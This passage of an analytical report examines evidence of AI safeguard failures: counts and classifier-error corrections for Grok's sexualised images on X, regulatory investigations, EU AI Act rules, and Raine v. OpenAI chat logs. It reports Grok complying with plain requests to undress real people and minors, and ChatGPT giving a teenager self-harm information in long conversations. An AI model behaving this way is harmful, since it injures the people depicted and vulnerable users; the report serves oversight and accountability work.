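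These intervals don't apply to Bouchaud's study, because without a random sample nobody can calculate how far its 53 percent might be from the share for all of @Grok's images that week. Bouchaud says that the collection is not exhaustive and claims nothing beyond it. Bouchaud found 30 images of barely dressed minors in 20,000 images, while CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in another 20,000. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference, since a count of 30 would normally vary between about 20 and 43. The different definitions and dates are more likely reasons, along with whatever each automatic search missed.

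### Classifier error

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier is always right. Correcting for its mistakes requires two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of sexualised images that it flags, like the hit rate of a fingerprint test. Specificity (Sp) is the share of other images that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of sexualised images, the share q that the classifier flags is

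q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first part is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

This correction dates from 1978 and has become popular again now that AI models do so much labelling. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a separate set of examples that people have labelled. If both were 0.95 for CCDH's tool, then p = (0.65 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60/0.90, or about 67 percent, and the total would rise from 3.0 to 3.1 million.

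CCDH describes the tool's accuracy with an F1 score of 95 percent, which doesn't supply either number. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised:

F1 = 2 × correct flags/(2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses).

A tool with few false alarms and many misses can have the same F1 as one with many false alarms and few misses. F1 also doesn't count the images that a tool correctly doesn't flag, and specificity can't be calculated without them. All three invented tools in this table would flag 65 percent of CCDH's sample and have an F1 of 95 percent.

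| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Sexualised images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 59% | 2.7 million |
| 0.95 | 0.907 | 65% | 3.0 million |
| 0.905 | 1.00 | 72% | 3.3 million |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so the F1 score still limits the true total to between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one from sampling error. But this holds only if CCDH measured the F1 score on a similar mix of images. If one image in ten were sexualised, the tool in the middle row would have an F1 score of 68 percent, because it would then raise nearly as many false alarms as correct flags.

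*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, that is, when the classifier is little better than guessing. This value is at least 0.85 throughout the table, so instability isn't a problem for the estimate of three million.

False alarms distort a count more when the images are rare. If a classifier with a specificity of 99.5 percent had searched CCDH's sample for images of children on its own, it would have produced about 100 false alarms, as many as the images of children CCDH counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an AI model labels a sample of posts every day. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches a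 tenth of the measured share. For CCDH's images of children, that would be one false alarm in 2,000 images.

CCDH's figure for children is credible because people checked the flagged images by hand and threw out the doubtful ones. The estimate is still too low, because this check could not recover images that the automatic search had missed. If the search found four fifths of the images of children, the true total would be about 29,000 rather than 23,000. CCDH also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so the count may leave out the worst images, which would lower the estimate further.

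A bigger sample doesn't reduce classifier error. If the New York Times' 525,000 images were a random sample, the sampling error would be about a tenth of a percentage point, but a classifier that consistently mistook gym clothes for underwear would still mislabel about the same share of images as it would in a sample of 500.

Bouchaud reports that a manual inspection of 100 images confirmed the shares for minimal attire and for women. If the true share were 53 percent, a sample this small could show anything from about 43 to 63 percent, so the check would catch a very inaccurate classifier but not a mediocre one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which is about AI reviews of scientific papers, reports its human check better. It gives the raw results, 61 of 70 for sensitivity and 91 of 94 for specificity, and recalculates the final estimate 10,000 times with those two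 rates varied at random, so the published interval includes uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy.

### Objections to the counts

CCDH's three million includes swimwear, which is the most obvious complaint about the figure. Even a photorealistic picture of an invented swimmer on a beach would count. AI Forensics answered a version of this complaint in its later policy brief, arguing that the law pays too much attention to explicit images and that a picture of a woman in a bikini, or of a Muslim woman without her hijab, can also be abusive if she never agreed to it. X has since moved its own rule in the same direction, announcing in mid-January that @Grok would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

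But AI Forensics' answer depends on consent, which CCDH did not measure. CCDH didn't collect the requests or the original photographs, so it acknowledges that it can't tell how many pictures lacked consent, how many Grok invented from scratch, or how many started out as sexualised photographs. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes* notes that CCDH's figure may be inflated for this reason. CCDH's label, "sexualized images", is accurate, but it may include images in which Grok didn't undress anyone.

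Many people did read it that way. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, calls all three million images non-consensual. Similarly, The Independent's *'Abusive' AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) described the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's result as people "with their clothes digitally removed". Offlimits told the Dutch court that 23,000 of the images qualify as child sexual abuse material. CCDH had said only that they were sexualised and appeared to show children, and a picture of a child in swimwear is not necessarily illegal. The court's summary kept closer to CCDH's wording.

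The requests are better evidence about consent. Bouchaud found that 95.3 percent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that 97.5 percent of those replies were to a post by someone else. So about 93 percent of the mentions appeared under another person's post. But these included mentions of every kind, and Bouchaud could establish only that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. AI Forensics' later brief describes all 50,000 mentions as requests for images, which makes these percentages look more relevant to consent than they are.

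Bouchaud also describes a pattern among the pictures of minors, in which a teenager would post a photograph of herself and ask Grok for something harmless, and other users would then reply asking for sexualised versions. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports on a smaller sample of roughly 500 posts, which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected and analysed. Nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The posts don't appear to be a random sample, so that share shouldn't be multiplied by 4.6 million, but it does make it hard to believe that most of the sexualised pictures were of willing or imaginary people.

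There is good reason to distrust the 2 percent, because age is harder to judge than clothing. The women in Bouchaud's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so a classifier that misjudges ages by four or five years will put many of them on the wrong side of 18. "18 or younger" also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and a person whom Grok invented has no true age. These problems matter less for Bouchaud's 30 images and CCDH's 101, because a person looked at those, and CCDH kept only people who were clearly under 18.

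A CCDH spokesperson told the South West Londoner that the estimates came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample". That is a fair defence of the figure for children, but less convincing for the three million figure, because CCDH says in its description of its method that an AI tool sorted those images.

All three studies cover only public posts on X. When Conger and colleagues published, Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so they show what Grok could produce but not how often it did.

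Images also disappear from X over time. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH identified were still publicly accessible on 15 January. A researcher who started collecting that day would have missed most of them.

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the work. Marc Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero in *AI Forensics vs. BigTech* that his organisation scrapes public content from services that offer researchers no official access, and that it bears the legal risk alone. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit, from researching the same kind of abuse. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending when CCDH published its count of Grok's images.

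Finally, a count of images doesn't show how often people viewed them. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content, so a picture seen by a million people counts a million times as much as one seen by a single person. Views are a better measure of the public's exposure, but the number of images is more useful for judging a safeguard, because the safeguard has failed by the time the image exists.

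### Which premises the counts support

Of the five premises of a safeguard failure, the account name establishes two, the model and the route. The counts provide their strongest evidence on scale. Even the New York Times' cautious estimate is 1.8 million images in nine days. If only 1% of those had been made from a real woman's photograph without her consent, that would still be 2,000 a day.

The output premise, that these pictures were harmful, holds for many of them, but the share is unknown. Women complained publicly about pictures of themselves, and the researchers who checked by hand saw sexualised images of children. Musk's denial doesn't contradict this. According to Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, Musk said he was not aware of Grok producing "any naked underage images", but most of the minors in Bouchaud's 30 images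 were wearing bikinis or transparent clothes.

The counts provide very little evidence for the safeguard premise. Like a hotline's counts, they leave out the requests that the service refused, so they don't show what share succeeded. The better evidence is how little effort users needed. Bouchaud found that @Grok complied with short requests in ordinary language, which AI Forensics summed up as "No circumvention required". Fortune (2026) reported that such requests still worked on 6 January.

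X has blamed users from the start. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's first official response, on 3 January, threatened people who prompted Grok for illegal material with suspension and legal consequences. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) reports that when Oregon and Virginia sued in November, the company said offenders had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That statement was about Grok Imagine and sexual material involving minors, and it could be true of some Grok Imagine users. It doesn't fit the replies that @Grok posted on X, because users there simply asked.

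Grok seems to have had no safeguard against making images of adults in bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it typically refused to make nude images but complied when users asked for revealing clothes. Its safeguard against nudity may therefore have worked fairly well, but it was probably never meant to stop most of the pictures in these counts.

The images of children are different, because the provider says it did have a safeguard against them. In a letter that the Amsterdam District Court quotes, the companies' lawyers wrote that xAI's protections against sexualised images of children "were further enhanced" on about 4 January. If so, some protection already existed when Grok made the images that Bouchaud had collected by 2 January, but it was ineffective, because plain requests got past it. It is also possible that the lawyers wrote "enhanced" about protections that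 xAI first introduced on about 4 January.

On 28 December, @Grok had also posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls, calling it a failure in safeguards. A chatbot can produce an apology for almost anything if a user asks for one, and it has no special access to information about its provider's filters, so the post wasn't necessarily an admission by the company, though several people took it as one.

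## From first reports to an official finding: the Grok investigations

In the Grok case, AI Forensics had a first count by 5 January 2026, and X announced new restrictions nine days later. The official investigations have been much slower. As of early December 2026, regulators in Britain and the EU have not decided whether X broke the law, and there is no sign of a decision in France or California, where authorities also opened cases in January.

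A single figure for the confirmation lag would hide this difference, so the table divides the lag for @Grok's pictures on X into intervals. They run from 25 December 2025, the first day of AI Forensics' collection, to 5 December 2026.

| Interval | In this case | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Output to detection | 25 December to the first count on 5 January | 11 days |
| Detection to attribution | The account name identified the service | 0 days |
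| Attribution to acknowledgement | 5 January to X's announcement on 14 January | 9 days, on a generous reading |
| Acknowledgement to fix | X announced the problem and the repair together | 0 days |
| Fix to independent retest | 14 January to a check on 20 January | 6 days |
| Output to official finding | 25 December to the present | 345 days so far |

The start and end dates behind the 11 days to detection are both approximate. Users had been asking @Grok to undress people throughout December, so the harmful outputs began before the 25th. Some people noticed them before 5 January. According to a timeline by AI Forensics, French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after the lawmakers Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel raised the matter.

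Attribution rarely takes no time at all. For the Taylor Swift images, that interval is still open after nearly three years.

A provider can also start repairs before it acknowledges anything. The companies' lawyers wrote that xAI had strengthened its protections for children on about 4 January, and on 9 January X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Both dates came before the acknowledgement, so the interval from acknowledgement to fix is negative whichever one counts as the fix.

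### What counts as an acknowledgement

The count of nine days to acknowledgement depends on how much the provider must concede for a statement to qualify. On 3 January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. He accepted that Grok could make such content but blamed the users. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on 14 January X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. (AI Forensics dates this statement to 15 January, probably because of time zones.) X so acknowledged that Grok had been doing this, but not that a safeguard had failed.

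The company came closer to an acknowledgement in November, after Virginia and Oregon sued it. By then xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the company's account that "bad actors" abused Grok's image tool and that it quickly strengthened its protections in response. The earlier protections were presumably too weak if they needed strengthening. If only this statement counts as an acknowledgement, the interval was 322 days.

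Whether X responded quickly enough is also debatable. Its announcement came 17 days after the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, whereas Microsoft blocked keywords in Designer within hours of the Swift story spreading. The New York Times estimated that @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January, so each day of delay did a lot of harm.

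A company concedes less by disclosing a legal risk than by acknowledging a failure, because it can disclose the risk while denying all fault. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, in a filing for its stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. Companies make such disclosures to warn investors about what courts might decide.

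xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user is better evidence. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that the company sued him in July, accusing him of getting around Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. By suing him, xAI attributed the images to Grok, so they reach the grade "confirmed by the provider", which the IWF's 16 images never did. Its claim that he circumvented the safeguards deserves more caution because it shifts the blame to him.

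### Why Grok's apology was not an admission

@Grok's apology of 28 December looked like a much earlier acknowledgement by the company. If xAI had written it, the company would have conceded nearly everything an outside monitor needs to show.

But a chatbot composes a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next, given the conversation so far and any instructions the provider has added. It will probably write an apology if a user asks for one, and it can also write a defiant refusal to apologise on request. Nobody at the company has to approve the reply before it appears.

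On 20 January, Grok produced no image when Euronews asked it for a sexual one, and replied that users "cannot reliably generate naked or half-naked images through Grok right now", Desmarais reports. AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals that same day. Treating the December apology as xAI's confession would, for consistency, mean also treating the January reply as xAI's assurance that the problem was over.

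The exchange is still evidence that Grok refused one request on a known date, but Grok's explanation of the refusal adds almost nothing. The company itself replied to Euronews with an automated message reading "legacy media lies".

The apology was a useful lead because it pointed to a particular picture, which a monitor could then save along with the request above it. That record would have been much stronger evidence than the apology.

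### Repairs and retests

The restriction of 9 January limited who could make images but not what the images could show. Verified users accounted for 22 percent of the images in AI Forensics' data before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued as before, the number of images would have fallen by about 78 percent, but the same share would have been sexualised. Payment also makes users easier to identify, as it did with ElevenLabs' customers. But X was still selling the capability people were complaining about, and AI Forensics accused it of monetising the restriction.

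The share of sampled @Grok images that showed people in minimal attire also fell, from around half in the last week of December to under 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. A loss of users alone doesn't explain this drop, unless paying users requested very different images from everyone else.

To cause such a fall, a filter would have had to stop about 90 percent of the requests that used to succeed, which would be a substantial repair. Suppose that 53 of every 100 images showed minimal attire, and that the other 47 stayed the same. For the share to drop below 10 percent, no more than five of the 53 could remain (5/52 is 9.6 percent).

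Users may also have made fewer such requests, since Musk had threatened them with consequences and the pictures were widely covered in the news. If these requests fell by 90 percent, the share would drop just as far without any filter. To tell the two explanations apart, a monitor would need to know how many requests @Grok refused. AI Forensics says only that the drop suggests "some safeguards were implemented".

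These images date from the day of X's announcement and the day before, so they can't show the effect of anything X switched on later. Either the new measures were already running, or earlier changes had produced most of the effect.

After X's announcement, users could still avoid the new restrictions by going to Grok's website or to Grok Imagine, according to Desmarais. Wired and AI Forensics had already reported on 7 January that people were using the website, grok.com, to make fully explicit pornography, far more graphic than the pictures @Grok posted on X.

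The evidence for this is weaker than news reports suggest. Some of the 2,000 mostly sexual conversations that AI Forensics analysed on 19 January may have taken place before the repair. Its finding that Grok could still make sexualised images on 20 January is more direct. That finding shows that the repair was incomplete across Grok's services, but without the number of attempts and successes, it does not show how often requests still worked.

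X's statement may well have been true, because it was about the Grok account on X. A company's statement describes the changes it made in the places it chose to make them. By retesting, outsiders can check whether the harmful output still appears, including by routes the statement leaves out. In an invented example, a researcher sends the same 100 requests to @Grok and to the website. Before the repair, 90 succeed on each, and afterwards five succeed on X and 90 on the website. The company has fixed what it said it fixed, but people can still get the pictures from the website.

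Reuters reporters later stated in their prompts to Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and it still complied some of the time. A provider can normally argue that its model had no way to determine whether someone had agreed to a picture, but that argument fails when the user has stated that they didn't.

In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on grok.com, according to Clubic. The pictures are evidence that the company had failed to remove harmful images. Unless they carried dates, they are only weak evidence that Grok was still producing such images, because someone could have made them before the repair five months earlier. Public guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating, which makes new pictures likely but doesn't prove that any particular picture was new.

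### The official investigations

The first official steps were quick. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X and xAI replied on time, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok that same day, so governments can evidently restrict a service long before a formal finding.

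Ofcom first gathers evidence. If it believes X broke the law, it issues a provisional decision, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final one. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When X announced a fix in January, Ofcom welcomed it but kept the case open to find out "what went wrong".

Nine months later the case was still at the evidence stage. An update of 14 October in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrows it to X's duties on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom had also been examining how X protects children from pornography, and had found that some material behind an age check was visible to users who had not proved they were adults. X corrected this immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without an official finding.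 The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but it shows that a regulator can find a safeguard failure and get it repaired without making the official finding that would end the confirmation lag. Ofcom has promised a further update this year.

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order protects evidence that outsiders cannot save themselves. It will soon expire with the case still undecided, unless the Commission extends it. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not yet made an official finding.

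The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before adding it. A missing report could be easier to prove than a failed filter, because submissions are recorded. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". If the Commission rules against X on these grounds, the public may still not learn which of Grok's safeguards were running in December 2025. The same is true of Ofcom's case, which also concerns the platform's duties.

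AI Forensics points out that the DSA covers Grok on X but not Grok's separate website and apps. The January repair had roughly the same scope.

Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges had taken charge of the French case, after Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. The prosecutor wants them to place Musk, xAI and several others under formal investigation. Reuters describes the case as being about algorithms and fraudulent data, so it is unclear how much of this step concerns Grok's pictures.

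California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January but does not appear to have announced a result. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against the company. Both rely on consumer protection law. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that executives decided to let users make non-consensual sexual images in order to increase Grok's market share. Virginia argues in its complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

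In this report's terms, the states allege that safeguards were absent, while the company's reference to "bad actors" implies that they were ineffective. Pictures alone can't always show which is true, but internal documents could, and the states can ask a court to make the company produce them. Virginia's complaint also makes the company's public promises part of the legal case. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses the company of misleading users with "false reassurances".

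The Amsterdam District Court reached an interim judgement in the case that Offlimits brought in February. Summary proceedings like this one provide quick, provisional relief, and a court that later hears the full evidence can come to a different conclusion.

| Authority | Opened | Latest known step | Age on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| French authorities | 2 January | Investigating judges took over a case against X, 7 May | 337 days |
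| Ofcom | 12 January | Narrowed to illegal content, 14 October | 327 days |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Opening of the investigation | 325 days |
| European Commission | 26 January | Opening of formal proceedings | 313 days |

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the data protection authorities of Britain and Ireland have also opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images.

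### Why closed cases give too short an average

An average of how long completed investigations took would leave out all four cases in the table. Such an average makes confirmation look faster than it is, because the quick cases finish first.

Suppose authorities open 100 cases on the same day, and half take 60 days to close and half take 900. A year later, only the 50 quick cases have closed, so the average for closed cases is 60 days. The true average for all 100 is 480. Including the open cases at their current age raises the estimate to 212.5 days (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 365), still less than half the true average.

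It is safer to report the share of cases still open after a given time. Here, half are open after a year, and that will remain correct however long the slow ones last. When cases start on different dates, statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a case closes, they take the cases known to have lasted that long, calculate the share that stayed open, and multiply these shares together. For example, if one of five cases closes on day 60, another is too recent to have reached day 200, and one of the other three closes on day 200, the estimated share still open after 200 days is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent. The recent case counts only for as long as it has been observed, so it is included in the first fraction but not the second.

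By this method, 100 percent of the Grok investigations are still open after 300 days, and there is no estimate of when they will end. The best guide is probably an older case under the same law. On 3 December, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Those proceedings opened in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding, and Meta can still reply. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the late summer of 2028. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, but it suggests that 313 days is not unusually long.

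Some cases never close. If Microsoft never announces a result of its investigation into the Swift images, an average of closed cases will leave that case out.

### Whether an outsider's report starts a legal clock

Several laws set deadlines for AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table gives the time limits as originally adopted.

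| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider has relevant information about a serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
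| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | The company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for most other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, for developers of frontier models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

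Article 73 probably doesn't apply to Grok's pictures, because "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, and a general image generator isn't normally one of them. California's law doesn't fit either, since even three million sexualised pictures would not be a "critical safety incident". That term covers deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

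The Code of Practice is voluntary but more relevant, because xAI signed its safety chapter, as AI Forensics notes. A lawyer could argue that thousands of sexual images made without consent breach rules that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harm the mental health of the people depicted. If so, and if xAI knew of the images by the 5 January count, its 15 days to report them ended by 20 January. Companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI sent one.

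An outsider's report can start these clocks only by informing the provider, because each one depends on what the provider knows. The Code suggests that companies look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. A monitor who wants the clock to run should send the company specific evidence, with links and times, and keep proof of delivery. In California, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the developer's 15 days still run from when it discovers the incident.

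In the Grok case, the deadline that is known to have got an answer was set by a regulator. Ofcom acted on public reports, sent a letter with a deadline of its own choosing, and had replies within four days.

### The EU ban of December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that a new ban in the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. An outsider's report can matter legally under the ban, although it sets no deadline in days. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with an exception where national law provides a defence.

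A provider breaks either part by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A provider of a general-purpose system breaks it if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

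People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

The words "reported misuse" give outside monitors a role. The law doesn't limit who may report, so a hotline or researcher can presumably put a provider on notice. If the provider then does nothing, its inaction counts against its safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' explanation of the change, lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A retest showing that plain requests still worked after a report would therefore be strong evidence of a breach, though a single picture that got past the safeguards would not prove one.

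The "reproducible" condition is harder to meet for CSAM, because a tester who replicated the output could be committing a crime by making the material, and Britain's scheme for authorised testing isn't running yet. Repeated outputs from the service itself could meet the condition instead. In January, @Grok's public replies would have provided these without anyone running a test.

Many of those replies would still have been legal under the new ban. Its recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed adults whose intimate parts are not visible, and most of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious fit that description. For children, the law relies on an older EU definition that requires sexually explicit conduct or the display of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, so many pictures of children in swimwear probably fall outside the ban. Like Offlimits, Vergnolle counts all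 23,000 of CCDH's estimated images of children as CSAM, although many may not meet this definition. The fully explicit images of identifiable people on Grok's website would much more clearly fall under the ban if someone made them today without the consent of the people depicted.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. The delays support that criticism, but the ban closes a gap in the DSA because it applies to an AI system wherever people use it, including on Grok's own website and app.

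## Chat logs as evidence: Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April at age 16. Adam had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first mostly for schoolwork, and later wrote to it about his distress. His parents learned of these conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco, quotes the conversations at length.

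The conversations leave almost no doubt that ChatGPT produced these words, and they are strong evidence that a safeguard failed. They do not establish whether that failure caused Adam's death.

### What an account log settles

The Raines had their son's account, whereas the IWF had 16 images and a stranger's claim about where they came from. An account log shows that a conversation took place on the provider's own service, so it supports both the model premise and the route premise. It records when the messages were sent and usually which model was used, in this case GPT-4o. It also contains both sides of the exchange, so a reader can see what the user asked, whether the chatbot refused at first, and what came before it complied.

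The model version is the least certain of these details, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name. The family's lawyers cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about a flattering update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and then had to withdraw. It is therefore not direct evidence about the version he used, though earlier versions may have had a milder form of this fault.

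OpenAI does not seem to dispute that the conversations are real. On 25 November, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that Adam's family had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and said it had given the court the transcripts. That objection makes sense only if the quoted passages are genuine. The attribution therefore reaches the grade "confirmed by the provider", 228 days after Adam's death and 91 days after his parents sued.

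### What the moderation system flagged

OpenAI uses automatic classifiers to score messages for signs of self-harm and other risks. According to the family, the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or notified his parents.

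Outside monitors almost never get evidence like this. A provider can often argue that it could not have known about one harmful conversation among millions. That argument is much weaker if the provider's own software repeatedly flagged the conversation as dangerous, and the question becomes why the flags led to no action.

The family's lawyers don't explain how they obtained the scores where they present them. They write that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam "in real-time", but they also attribute scores to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. The lawyers could have run the saved messages through that tool after Adam's death. The scores would then show what OpenAI's technology could have detected, but not what the company's systems recorded while he was alive. OpenAI's internal records would show whether its systems scored the messages at the time.

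A flag also doesn't mean the company should have taken drastic action at once. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of 377, scored 50 percent or less. Messages that show a real risk are rare, so most flags on a large service could be false alarms even if the tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8 percent accuracy, as OpenAI claims in a statement the family cites.

One flag may justify showing a helpline number, but it is a poor reason to call the police. Hundreds of flags on one account are stronger evidence that the user is in danger, especially when they become more frequent. They could still be false alarms, for instance if the user were writing a novel about suicide, but a trained person who read the 23 highest-scoring messages in context would probably have known within minutes whether the danger was real.

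The classifier also missed a photograph that should have caused alarm. Adam sent it on the night he died, and by the family's account it scored 0 percent for self-harm. They argue that the system had months of context by then. A tool that scores each item separately can't use that context, even if the company has stored it.

### Which safeguards failed

Flags that led to no action show that a safeguard failed only if OpenAI meant the flags to trigger action. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, describes the company's protections. The table compares that description with the family's account.

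| Safeguard | What happened, according to the family | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to give self-harm instructions, since early 2023 | ChatGPT gave Adam such information in several conversations | Ineffective |
| Automatic blocking of replies that go against the safety training | The replies reached him | Ineffective, if it was running on his account at the time |
| Human review of dangerous conversations | Nobody intervened | Apparently absent, since OpenAI described it only for users planning to harm others |
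| Ending the conversation | It never happened | Absent |

OpenAI wrote that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but it doesn't explain why no one at the company looked at the conversations. Reviewers could have done so without calling the police.

The family argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and had once refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. In each case ChatGPT declined a single request, so these examples show that firm refusals were possible, but not that OpenAI had a working way to end a conversation.

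In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company added that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam, so it confirms that the fault exists but not that it occurred in his conversations. (OpenAI has since retrained ChatGPT for such conversations and, according to The Decoder, reported more than 95 percent reliability in longer ones.)

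Test results support the admission. The family's lawyers cite OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5, which also gives scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers sent them one at a time, but only 73.5 percent of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have used harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, anyone who saw only the score for single requests would have badly overestimated the safeguard.

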